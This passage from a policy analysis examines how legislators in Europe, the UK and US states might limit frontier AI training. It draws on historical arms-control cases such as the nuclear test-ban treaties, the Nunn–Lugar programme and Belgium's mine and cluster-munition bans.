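Individual MEPs have spoken in favour of limits on frontier AI, but the European Parliament does not appear to have formally requested a law. At a meeting in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, said that "political momentum is gathering towards a moratorium on AI development". The quotation comes from *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, an account of the meeting by PauseAI, a campaign group whose head spoke there. Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member, wanted to regulate the pace of development.

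The larger groups have worried more about depending on American companies. In May they debated Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills, and called for investment in European alternatives, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* (2026). Such investment would add developers to the race. A June *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (2026), which asked for a permanent committee on AI, mentions superintelligence mainly as part of a strategic contest in which Europe is behind.

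In autumn 2026 MEPs voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that included a call for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* says the agreement would cover technologies with global security implications. Most of the resolution concerns AI in elections and public administration, so the vote is poor evidence that MEPs support a limit on training.

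Von der Leyen, whose Commission could propose a limit, told MEPs in September that frontier AI development should slow down. She offered to meet the leading companies and to work with Canada, Britain and others on testing models, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She did not announce a bill. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are based outside Europe. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, according to MLex (2026), so a general pause on training would need a new law or an amendment.

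PauseAI's head, Maxime Fournes, argues that Europe has leverage anyway because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips. But the Dutch government licenses exports of those machines, and MEPs have no vote on the licences.

MEPs vote on most important EU treaties, but only after the Council has authorised the talks and the Commission, usually, has conducted them. Parliament can then accept or reject the finished text. In 2026 it approved the Council of Europe's AI convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A rejection can force changes. In February 2010 MEPs rejected an agreement that gave American investigators access to European bank transfer records, and in July they approved a version with more safeguards. But both governments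 wanted that agreement, so the threat of rejection carried weight. MEPs could not have used it to start talks that nobody else wanted.

### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

In May, ControlAI's list of supporters included 32 members of the UK's devolved legislatures. The Acts that define these legislatures' powers don't mention AI, but they reserve to Westminster several subjects that a ban on superintelligence would involve. For Scotland and Wales, these include national security, international relations, internet services and product safety. The Northern Ireland Assembly also cannot legislate on national security or international relations, and it needs a UK minister's consent to legislate on internet services.

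When judges decide whether a devolved law is valid, they consider its purpose as well as its wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court let Scotland ban cigarette displays in shops because the ban aimed to improve public health, a devolved subject. A Scottish ban on superintelligence would be much harder to defend. ControlAI's definition of superintelligence rests on national security, which is reserved to Westminster, so a member who copied it into a Scottish bill would practically concede that the bill was outside the Scottish Parliament's powers.

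Devolved legislatures control planning and most public services. They could make data centres harder to build or restrict how hospitals use AI, but a developer could still train its models elsewhere. They also cannot block a ban passed at Westminster. By convention, the UK Parliament does not normally legislate on devolved subjects without the devolved legislatures' consent, but no court will enforce this. There is a good practical reason to decide the matter for the whole UK, since a company could escape a Scottish ban by moving to England.

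### What American states have enacted

American states can legislate on any subject the Constitution does not bar them from, and two of the largest have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and disclose the extent to which outsiders assessed a model, though they need not commission an independent audit. They may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

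Neither law caps the size of a training run or lets an official pause one. Both states considered going further. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required yearly independent audits and the ability to shut a model down, and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar bar on release in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it.

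*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill he withdrew earlier in 2026, which covers safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers. His bill would not limit training either.

### Pre-emption and foreign affairs

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle lawyers call **pre-emption**. Congress can say in a statute that states may not regulate something. Courts can also infer pre-emption when federal rules cover a subject so thoroughly that they leave no room for state ones, when a company could not obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

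State laws that interfere with foreign policy are especially vulnerable. In 1996 Massachusetts restricted state purchases from companies that did business in Burma. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions, which the president could tighten or lift. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the Massachusetts law because it weakened the bargaining power that Congress had given the president.

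In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court held by 5 to 4 that a California law had to yield to the president's foreign policy. The law required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims. President Clinton had meanwhile agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a voluntary fund, though the agreement did not expressly forbid state disclosure laws.

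If the United States and China signed an agreement on AI, companies could use *Garamendi* to challenge a state pause that conflicted with it. They would have a much weaker case if they relied only on talks or a presidential speech about winning the AI race. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court refused to let President George W. Bush make Texas courts follow an international ruling without authority from Congress. A state would be safest if it justified a pause by the danger to its own residents. A clause that lifted the pause if China kept training AI would invite a challenge. States cannot negotiate an agreement with China themselves, because the Constitution forbids them to make treaties.

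### Federal efforts to displace state AI laws

In early December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrode state AI laws, well over a year after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on them. Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to sue states and made those with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, sought comments on a statement that conflicting state AI laws are already pre-empted, Broadband Breakfast reports. A court would not have to accept the agency's view.

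A lawsuit can put pressure on a state before any judge rules. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which covered automated decisions such as those about jobs and loans. In May 2026, before a ruling, the state replaced it with a law that relies largely on notifying people. The suits may not have been decisive, since Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original act from the start.

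The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft they published in June. The version they introduced in July would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. A cap on training is none of these, so the bill, read literally, would still let a state enact one.

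In November Trahan outlined a new version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill will lapse in January along with all the others.

Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told Keith's panel that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses. This complaint is reasonable for state AI laws in general but weaker for laws on frontier models, because the FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both start at 10²⁶ training operations, and few small businesses could afford a training run that large.

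State leaders are not asking for control over the largest risks. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that in November the National Governors Association accepted federal oversight of national and international risks, as long as states could regulate how people use AI. Fiefia also wants the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

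### Whether one large state can set the national rule

Companies sometimes apply California's rules everywhere because its market is too large to give up, as carmakers have done with its emission standards. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although farmers in other states bore most of the cost. California might therefore be able to ban the sale of a model trained above a cap, wherever it was trained.

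SB 53 partly supports this argument. Anyone in the country can read a safety plan that a developer publishes for California, and New York rewrote its act to resemble the Californian one. But the leading developers had already promised to publish such plans, so the law required little new from them. A cap would burden them far more, and they might withhold their best models from California instead.

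California also has leverage over AI companies that it did not have over pig farmers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there. It could try to regulate how they develop models as well as what they sell. But it would lose more jobs and tax revenue than any other state if they moved away.

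## What retired officials can and cannot do for a proposal

Campaigns for limits on AI also recruit former officials, such as defence ministers, generals and heads of the civil service. These people lost most of their means of turning a proposal into law when they left office.

| What office gave them | What is left |
|---|---|
| A vote, if they were also legislators | None, unless they keep a seat |
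| Staff who could draft a bill or check a claim | Whatever help a university, think tank or campaign offers |
| Current intelligence | What the government chooses to share |
| Authority to negotiate for the state | Private conversations that bind nobody |

Governments can punish critics by revoking their access to intelligence. In January 2025 Donald Trump cancelled the security clearances of about 50 former officials, nearly all of whom had signed a public letter during the 2020 election campaign. The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for Americans to negotiate disputes with foreign governments without authority, although no court has ever convicted anyone under it.

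Former officials keep their reputation, their contacts and their knowledge of how governments reach decisions. They are also freer to disagree in public than most serving officials. But some of their expertise goes out of date. A minister who left office in 2019 still knows how a Cabinet committee works but never had a briefing on today's AI models.

Britain is an exception because some retired officials there can still vote on legislation. Ministers normally sit in Parliament and can stay there after losing their jobs, and prime ministers often give retired ministers and senior officials peerages that let them sit in the House of Lords. Robin Butler, who ran the civil service from 1988 to 1998, became a member of the Lords. American cabinet secretaries may not sit in Congress while they serve, so most have no vote there after they leave.

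### What the former ministers' names changed

Butler and 15 former ministers were among the MPs and peers who signed the September 2026 letter backing Alex Sobel's ban, according to a Guardian count that Stan repeats. All 16 could therefore vote on the bill if it reached them. Their former jobs gave them no extra votes, but might have helped them win more coverage for the ban, get better access to ministers or change policy.

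Retired officials' effect on press coverage is the easiest to see. Journalists used the former titles to show that the letter was serious, as they had with ControlAI's earlier statement. In December 2025 City AM said that campaign's leaders included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former environment minister. But AI was already in the news. LBC reports that two days before the letter, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, faced questions about AI in the Commons, and that on the same day an Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to Davies, the insider Ben Lake cited when he previewed his November debate was an engineer who had just left Anthropic. A recent employee knows much more about the technology than Butler does, though less about government.

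There is little sign that the letter helped ControlAI gain access to government. By May 2026 the group had already presented a draft bill to the prime minister's office. Former ministers among its earlier supporters may have helped arrange that presentation, but no published record shows that they did.

Ministers had refused to back the ban three days before the letter, as Figueiredo reported, and they gave the same answer afterwards. At Labour's conference that autumn, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He claimed that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build one and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a leading model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied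 that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners but is unlikely to have committed a crime.

Burnham changed his emphasis at the end of November, but 10 Downing Street's announcement did not mention the letter. Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* credited the AI Security Institute's warning and that week's cyberattack instead. The former ministers may have influenced him privately, or made it easier for him to talk about AI without ridicule. Nobody outside government can test either possibility, because nobody can know what Burnham would have done without the former ministers.

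American campaigners had tried something similar in October 2025. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior military post), and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed a public call for a ban on superintelligence. The Independent's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reported that the organisers also recruited conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to appeal to Trump's movement. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted that Trump's science adviser had recently dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI. Nearly a year later, Trump was promising to encourage superintelligence.

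### Generals and defence secretaries in 1999

Retired officials had a better chance to influence legislators when the US Senate considered the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because senators had to vote on it and many cared about military advice. In early 1998 President Clinton won the support of four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, according to the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*. In the week before the October 1999 vote, six former defence secretaries, including Schlesinger and Cheney, wrote to Senate leaders to oppose the treaty. They asked senators to preserve America's right to test nuclear weapons, because they expected confidence in the country's arsenal to decline without testing.

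Military opinion was less united than the four endorsements suggest. A senator opposed to the treaty listed two other former chairmen, Thomas Moorer and John Vessey, as fellow opponents in a hearing transcript published by the Federation of American Scientists. He said four former CIA directors also opposed it, including two who had served under Clinton.

Senators used these names mainly to defend positions they already held. Jon Kyl had been gathering votes against the treaty for months when he began a speech with the six secretaries' letter (Congressional Record, 1999). Senator Hutchison found the letter "even more chilling" than doubts General John Shalikashvili had once expressed as chairman (U.S. Senate, *Senate Floor Speech*). She said its signatories came from both parties, but all six had run the Pentagon under Republican presidents. A senator arguing for the treaty called the list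 "impressive" but said he would rely on the current leadership's assurances instead (Congressional Record).

The six former secretaries' letter probably did not defeat the treaty. Kyl already had the votes to block it before they wrote, though the Heritage Foundation's *The Shalikashvili Report on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* observes that the treaty fell nearly 20 votes short after the letter. James Schlesinger's private work may have mattered more. According to the Acronym Institute, he and Kyl began lobbying Republican senators in earnest that September, when the treaty's supporters still believed that 20 to 25 senators were undecided.

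The supporters had the more impressive endorsements. The serving chairman and vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the four service chiefs all backed the treaty, and the Arms Control Association called it "shocking" that senators put their own judgement ahead of the chiefs'. The vote still split almost entirely by party, International Information Programs reported. Richard Lugar, a Republican senator with a long record on arms control, visibly hurt the treaty's chances when he announced his opposition on 7 October, because his colleagues trusted him on the subject and he had a vote.

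In 1997 Schlesinger and two other signatories of the 1999 letter, Caspar Weinberger and Donald Rumsfeld, testified against a treaty banning chemical weapons, but the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26. According to the Acronym Institute, Clinton had negotiated nearly 30 conditions with Republican senators chosen by their leader. Bob Dole, who had left the Senate the year before, endorsed the treaty on the eve of the vote. His support made voting yes somewhat safer politically for wavering Republicans, but the conditions had already given them reasons to do so.

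After the 1999 defeat, Clinton asked Shalikashvili, by then retired, to look for a way forward on the test-ban treaty. In January 2001 Shalikashvili recommended that the Senate reconsider the treaty, but George W. Bush, who took office that month, never asked the Senate to do so.

### The 2007 appeal for a world without nuclear weapons

Four former officials had more success in changing what presidents said. George Shultz and Henry Kissinger had been secretaries of state under Republican presidents, William Perry had been Clinton's defence secretary, and Sam Nunn was a former Democratic senator who had backed the 1992 halt to nuclear testing. In January 2007 the Wall Street Journal published their article *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, which proposed abolition as a goal and listed steps towards it, including taking missiles off high alert, ending production of material for bombs and getting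 the test-ban treaty through the Senate.

In 1999, Henry Kissinger urged the Senate to postpone its vote on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and Frank Carlucci and Melvin Laird signed a letter from former defence secretaries opposing it. In 2008, Kissinger, George Shultz, William Perry and Sam Nunn published their second appeal for a world without nuclear weapons, and Carlucci and Laird gave it their general support.

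Both candidates for president in 2008 spoke in favour of a world without nuclear weapons. In April 2009 President Obama committed the United States to seeking one, and the UN Security Council endorsed the aim in September. Obama had written sympathetically about the nuclear freeze campaign as a student in 1983, so the four retired officials did not give him the idea. They probably made it safer to endorse, because an opponent who called the goal naive would also be calling Kissinger naive.

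The effect on votes is less clear. In December 2010 the Senate voted 71 to 26 to approve New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Thirteen Republicans voted yes, three weeks after Shultz, Kissinger and three other Republican former secretaries of state published an article in favour. But Obama had also promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear weapons, and several Republicans had made such funding a condition of their support.

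The appeal did not lead to a vote on the test-ban treaty. Obama said he would seek ratification but never had the 67 Senate votes he needed. He retired fewer warheads than any of the three presidents before him, and New START expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

### Experiments on endorsements

Political scientists have measured how endorsements affect public opinion by telling randomly chosen people about them. In *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (2018), James Golby, Peter Feaver and Kyle Dropp surveyed about 5,500 Americans on possible military operations and told some of them that senior military leaders supported or opposed the operation. Military opposition cut public support by 7 percentage points and military approval raised it by 3, with the largest effects among Republicans.

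These were the views of serving commanders on war, and people may give less weight to a retired general's opinion of AI. But Tyler Jost and Joshua Kertzer's *Armies and Influence* suggests that some of this authority would carry over. It found that Americans give extra weight to officials with military experience even on diplomatic questions, where soldiers have no special expertise. It also looked at cases where officials from the same party disagree.

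An endorsement has less effect once people have sided with their party on an issue. Alexandra Guisinger and Elizabeth Saunders compared several international issues in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (2017) and found that experts could move opinion where Democrats and Republicans did not yet differ much. Where they already did, people tended to follow their own party. Experts may still be able to move opinion on AI, since about half of the people in each party told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about it. That could change if voters come to associate a ban with Bernie Sanders and its rejection with Trump.

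Experiments also tend to give respondents one endorsement at a time. Anyone following the 1999 debate would have heard generals on one side and defence secretaries on the other, so each group probably had less effect than an experiment would suggest.

None of this shows that endorsements change laws. A June 1999 poll conducted for supporters of the test-ban treaty found that about four in five Americans wanted it approved, so a few more points of public support would hardly have mattered. Senators have their own staff and briefings, and many know the retired officials personally. They may listen to a retired official because they need someone to cite if a vote proves unpopular, a motive that surveys of the public cannot measure.

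Experiments on legislators are much rarer. Adam Zelizer published two in 2019, both run in an American state legislature. Some members received briefings on bills, and colleagues who shared their offices also became more likely to cosponsor those bills. This is consistent with Lugar's influence in 1999, and suggests that a retired official might do more by persuading one respected legislator than by signing an open letter.

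Former officials get a hearing more easily than most campaigners. On 6 October 1999 the Senate Armed Services Committee (1999) heard from the serving defence secretary and chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then gave Schlesinger and Shalikashvili a panel each.

### When former officials may lobby

Lobbying rules limit how soon former officials can use their contacts. In Britain, former ministers are expected to seek advice before taking an outside job within two years of leaving office, and they are normally advised not to lobby the government during that time. An advisory committee handled these cases until the government abolished it in October 2025. The prime minister's independent adviser on standards now handles cases involving former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission handles those involving the most senior former officials. The rules are not law, but the government can ask a former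 minister to repay severance money after a serious breach.

Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025 on condition that he did not lobby ministers for two years after leaving office. That restriction ended two months before Sobel introduced his bill. George Osborne, a former chancellor who left government in 2016, faced no such wait when he joined OpenAI. Peers may not take payment for parliamentary advice or services, but they can campaign unpaid, so the rules do not stop Browne from supporting ControlAI.

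American restrictions are criminal law, and they can apply to unpaid work:

- Former cabinet secretaries may not contact their old department, or senior presidential appointees elsewhere, on someone else's behalf for two years.
- Most other senior officials must stay away from their old department for one year, and generals and admirals of the top two ranks from the Pentagon for two.
- Former senators may not lobby Congress for two years, and former House members for one.
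- Former officials may never represent anyone else before the government in a specific case or contract that they worked on themselves.

A retired defence secretary can lobby senators immediately after leaving office, because the restrictions on former executive officials do not generally cover lobbying Congress. Former officials can also campaign for a law in public through open letters, newspaper articles and sworn testimony. However, the rules delay private approaches to the executive by the people with the most recent knowledge.

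### Speaking out after leaving office

Critics complain that former officials express doubts only once they no longer have to act on them. In March 2024 Viscount Camrose, then AI minister, told the Lords that the government had reservations about Lord Holmes's bill to create an AI authority. City AM reports that by December 2025, after leaving office, he was calling for binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models. Legislators have reason to ask whether he would still support those rules if he were a minister who had to fund and enforce them and take the blame if they failed.

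The usual reply is that these officials could not speak freely in office. A British minister has to defend the government's policy or resign, and a civil servant in Butler's position may not campaign at all. Camrose's 2024 speech is therefore better evidence of the Sunak government's policy than of his own opinion. He may also have changed his mind, since AI systems became far more capable in those 21 months.

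A few ministers do resign, though. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath gave up his post as a health minister in 2003 because he opposed the invasion of Iraq, and he later returned to government. In February 2026 he argued in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain should lead a pause. He was out of office by then, so he gave up much less by taking this position than he had in 2003.

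To judge whether former officials held a view while in power, their record in office is a better test than the date they signed a statement. Shultz supported Ronald Reagan at the 1986 Reykjavik summit when Reagan discussed abolishing nuclear weapons with Mikhail Gorbachev, so his 2007 call for abolition repeated a view he had held in office. Kissinger had no such record. The evidence for recent British ministers is mostly in government files, which normally open after 20 years, so Camrose's will not be public until the mid-2040s.

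## What legislators achieved in earlier arms control

Legislators who tried to limit weapons in the past produced four kinds of result: a recorded opinion, support for a government that was already negotiating, a funded programme, or a national ban. The nine cases below all have votes or lists of sponsors on record, along with the government's response, but they are not a fair sample. Historians and campaigners write about New Zealand's nuclear-free law because it passed. Few people remember the earlier defeat of Richard Prebble, the member whose bills led up to that law. PA's *Anti-nuclear bill thrown out* reported that he lost a bill by 37 votes to 21 in 1976. Most failed bills are not followed by a success that leads people to look them up. The cases can therefore show how legislators succeeded, but not how often they did.

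### Votes that recorded an opinion

In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield proposed a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. President Reagan objected that it would lock in Soviet military superiority. In June the Republican-controlled Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected the proposal and endorsed Reagan's plan to cut warheads by a third (The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal*, 1982). The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a freeze by 26 votes to 9, with seven Republicans in favour (The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*).

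The White House paid little attention until the last days before the full House vote, then called or wrote to almost every wavering member. On 5 August the House voted 204 to 202 for a substitute text, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November*. The substitute put the nuclear freeze after deep cuts to equal levels instead of before them, the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained.

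That November the Democrats gained 26 House seats, and voters in eight of nine states approved freeze measures. The House passed a freeze resolution on 4 May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, after more than 40 hours of debate over seven weeks. Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* noted that both sides claimed victory. Reagan's supporters had added a clause that would end any freeze unless reductions followed within a set time, and NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* described the result as non-binding and largely symbolic. In October Kennedy tried to attach a freeze to a bill raising the government's borrowing limit, but senators set his amendment aside by 58 to 40, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*.

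The House resolution did not stop any weapon. Less than three weeks after passing it, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. At least 82 members must have supported both, since only 157 of the 435 had not voted for the freeze. Reagan kept building missiles and negotiated on his own terms. The freeze campaign may have hurried him, since he had announced his plan for reductions two months after Kennedy and Hatfield proposed theirs, but his officials had been preparing for talks since the previous year.

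German legislators had their government's support when they sought the removal of the American nuclear bombs kept in Germany. In March 2010 the governing parties joined the Social Democrats and Greens in a Bundestag motion, *Deutschland muss deutliche Zeichen für eine Welt frei von Atomwaffen setzen* (2010), which called on ministers to press NATO and Washington to remove the bombs. The coalition had already promised this in 2009, and Guido Westerwelle, the foreign minister, spoke in support. His government raised the matter in NATO, but other allies did not want the bombs withdrawn without Russian reductions, and in 2012 NATO decided to leave its nuclear forces as they were.

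Ten years after the vote, the United States was modernising the bombs it kept in Germany, according to Neue Entspannungspolitik's *DW exklusiv USA modernisieren Atombomben in Deutschland* (2020). By then some supporters were interpreting the motion more mildly. Kiesewetter (2015), a Christian Democrat, told the Bundestag that it had only ever meant clear signals about reductions in NATO's strategy, not a unilateral withdrawal.

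The Dutch parliament faced a more reluctant government. In April 2015 Sjoerd Sjoerdsma and members of two other parties asked ministers to join talks on abolishing nuclear weapons without prejudging the outcome (nonukes.nl, 2021). In May 2016, after a citizens' petition organised by the peace group PAX, a large majority of parliament told the government to work actively for negotiations on a ban (nonukes.nl, 2021).

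That October the United Nations voted on whether to open those negotiations, and the United States asked its NATO allies to vote no, according to NL Times' *Netherlands didn't vote on UN talks over international nuclear weapons ban* (2016). The Netherlands was the only NATO member to abstain. DutchNews.nl (2016) reported that foreign minister Bert Koenders said he sincerely supported a ban but that nobody had explained how to check compliance, and that PAX accused him of ignoring parliament again.

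The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend the talks in 2017, and it cast the only vote against the finished treaty. Its delegates said the treaty conflicted with NATO commitments and lacked adequate verification. The Dutch government (2019) told parliament that no fundamental obstacle in Dutch law prevented it from joining, but that it could not support the treaty. The Netherlands probably attended because of parliamentary pressure. Because the 2015 motion asked only for participation with an open mind, ministers could comply with it and still vote no.

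### Backing a president who was already negotiating

In August 1962 John F. Kennedy's administration offered the Soviet Union a ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and Moscow refused. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Church Fears Senate Will Reject Agreement*, Frank Church, a Democratic senator who favoured a ban, doubted in March 1963 that the Senate would approve a test-ban treaty that year. But he did not think the Senate was the main obstacle to signing one.

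In May 1963, Thomas Dodd and Hubert Humphrey introduced a resolution calling on Kennedy to offer a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and under water. Humphrey (1963), in *Minnesota Radio Tape of May 28, 1963*, counted 30 co-sponsors from both parties, and the newspaper report *34 Senators Ask New Push by U.S. to Limit A-Tests* put the total number of supporters at 34. Dodd argued that the United States could monitor such a ban without inspectors on Soviet soil, which avoided the dispute that had blocked a wider treaty. He had criticised the administration's proposals for a complete ban, so his sponsorship showed Kennedy that the limited ban had support beyond long-standing advocates such as Humphrey.

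Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow on 10 June, and negotiators agreed on a treaty within seven weeks. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed, according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Senate Votes to Ratify Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Kennedy had been arranging the talks before the senators acted, so they did not give him the idea. But before he had a text to defend, they showed him, and probably the Soviet leaders, that he had about half the votes he needed.

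Lyndon Johnson received similar help with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most countries never to acquire nuclear weapons. In January 1966 Senator John Pastore introduced a resolution in favour of stopping their spread. JTA's *52 Senators Oppose Nuclear Weapons for Israel and Other Lands* reports that he had 51 co-sponsors and cited the draft treaty the United States had presented in Geneva the previous August. The Senate adopted the resolution 84 to 0 in May (Voteview, *89th Congress > Senate > Vote 300*).

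Johnson's officials were then divided over whether to keep open the option of a shared NATO nuclear force, which the Soviet Union said was incompatible with any treaty. The unanimous vote helped those who wanted to give up the force in exchange for a treaty, and by the end of the year the government had moved toward their position. States began signing the treaty in 1968. When the Senate voted on the binding text in March 1969, 83 members supported it and 15 opposed it, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 16*. Elections had changed some of the membership, but it is also harder to oppose a general aim than a particular treaty.

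Such help works only if the president wants it. In February 1973 Edward Kennedy and 31 other senators, a group about as large as Dodd and Humphrey's, submitted *Senate Resolution 67* (Congressional Record, 1973), which urged the president to promote talks on a treaty that would also end underground tests. Richard Nixon instead agreed with the Soviet Union to limit the size of underground tests, and no treaty banning all of them opened for signature until 1996.

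### The Nunn–Lugar programme

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Sam Nunn worried that the Soviet Union might lose control of its nuclear weapons. He and Les Aspin, who chaired the Senate and House armed services committees, added a plan for $1 billion in Soviet aid to that year's defence authorization bill. They did this while negotiators were reconciling the House and Senate versions, so most members had never debated the plan.

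Nunn withdrew the plan after about a week. Conservative Republicans had attacked it, and some Democrats had just watched Harris Wofford win an upset Senate election in Pennsylvania by talking about needs at home. President Bush would not defend the plan. His administration said only that it had "no objection" to having the power to spend the money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill*.

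He then joined the Republican Richard Lugar, and the two briefed colleagues privately on the danger of loose weapons. They cut the sum and concentrated on destroying weapons, which was easier to present as defence than general aid. They also found a better bill to attach their proposal to, a minor one passed by the House that would let the president transfer surplus tanks and artillery to NATO allies under a treaty on conventional forces. The Senate was considering it just before adjournment, as the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991) shows.

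On 25 November, less than two weeks after Nunn's retreat, senators voted 86 to 8 for the weapons plan. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* reports that the whole aid package came to $700 million, including money to transport food and medicine. The final legislation let the Pentagon move $400 million from its existing budget to weapons destruction, so members did not have to vote for new spending. The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act*, a critical study, confirms the $400 million figure.

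The law allowed but did not require Bush to spend the money, and the Pentagon spent little of it in the first year. But Congress kept funding the programme, which over the next two decades helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy more than 900 long-range missiles. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their Soviet warheads to Russia by 1996. Some of this would have happened anyway, because arms treaties already required Moscow to scrap many missiles. Critics also argued that American money freed Russian funds for new weapons.

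The Soviet government wanted the programme. U.S. Congress' *The CFE Treaty Implementation Act* (1991) states that Mikhail Gorbachev had asked for Western help in dismantling Soviet weapons and that Bush had proposed cooperation. Nunn and Lugar had to persuade their colleagues to pay for a programme that both governments were prepared to accept.

### Belgium's bans on mines and cluster munitions

In 1995 Belgium became the first country to pass a comprehensive ban on anti-personnel landmines. The ban began as a bill by two senators, Roger Lallemand and Martine Dardenne. The defence minister raised concerns about soldiers' safety and solidarity with NATO, and objected that a Belgian law would clear no mines in Cambodia. The justice committees of both chambers handled the bill because it added mines to a 1933 list of prohibited weapons. The Senate's defence committee gave an opinion, which left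 out the minister's reservations.

The supporters accepted a modest law to get one quickly. Coveliers (1995) records in *Wetsontwerp betreffende anti-personenmijnen, valstrikmijnen en soortgelijke mechanismen* that the ban on anti-personnel mines would last five years and could be renewed, and that the army could keep its stock. The minister's representative first put this stock at 140,000 mines, then admitted to 340,000 when a member challenged him. He also maintained that troops could still use mines in an emergency, but Coveliers questioned the legal basis for this. Several members disliked the time limit but would not delay the bill to remove it, and the committee approved the bill unanimously.

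No Belgian company lost business when Belgium banned antipersonnel mines, because production had stopped in 1990, according to The Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy*. Parliament made the ban permanent the year after it passed, and Belgium joined the worldwide Mine Ban Treaty in 1998. Belgium played a leading part in the treaty negotiations, but Canada started them, and a large international campaign was already under way.

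Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, were a harder case because one Belgian firm, Forges de Zeebrugge, still made them. The Belgian Senate unanimously passed Senator Philippe Mahoux's ban on 7 July 2005 (Mampaey 2005, *Les armes à sous-munitions ne sont pas un enjeu économique*). The firm had fewer than 50 full-time staff, and only a handful of its engineers and technicians worked on cluster munitions (GRIP 2006). Even so, an amendment in the Chamber of Representatives would have exempted any munition with ten or fewer bomblets that destroyed or disabled themselves.

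Belgium's Chamber passed a strict ban on cluster bombs on 16 February 2006. The next day, Expatica's *Belgian news in brief, 17 February 2006* (2006) reported that the governing parties were ready to dilute it, partly to protect jobs but mainly to avoid a quarrel with the United States. Members introduced a follow-up bill within weeks, and the final law exempts certain precise anti-tank munitions. Most cluster bombs remained illegal, and in 2008 other countries agreed on a treaty against them.

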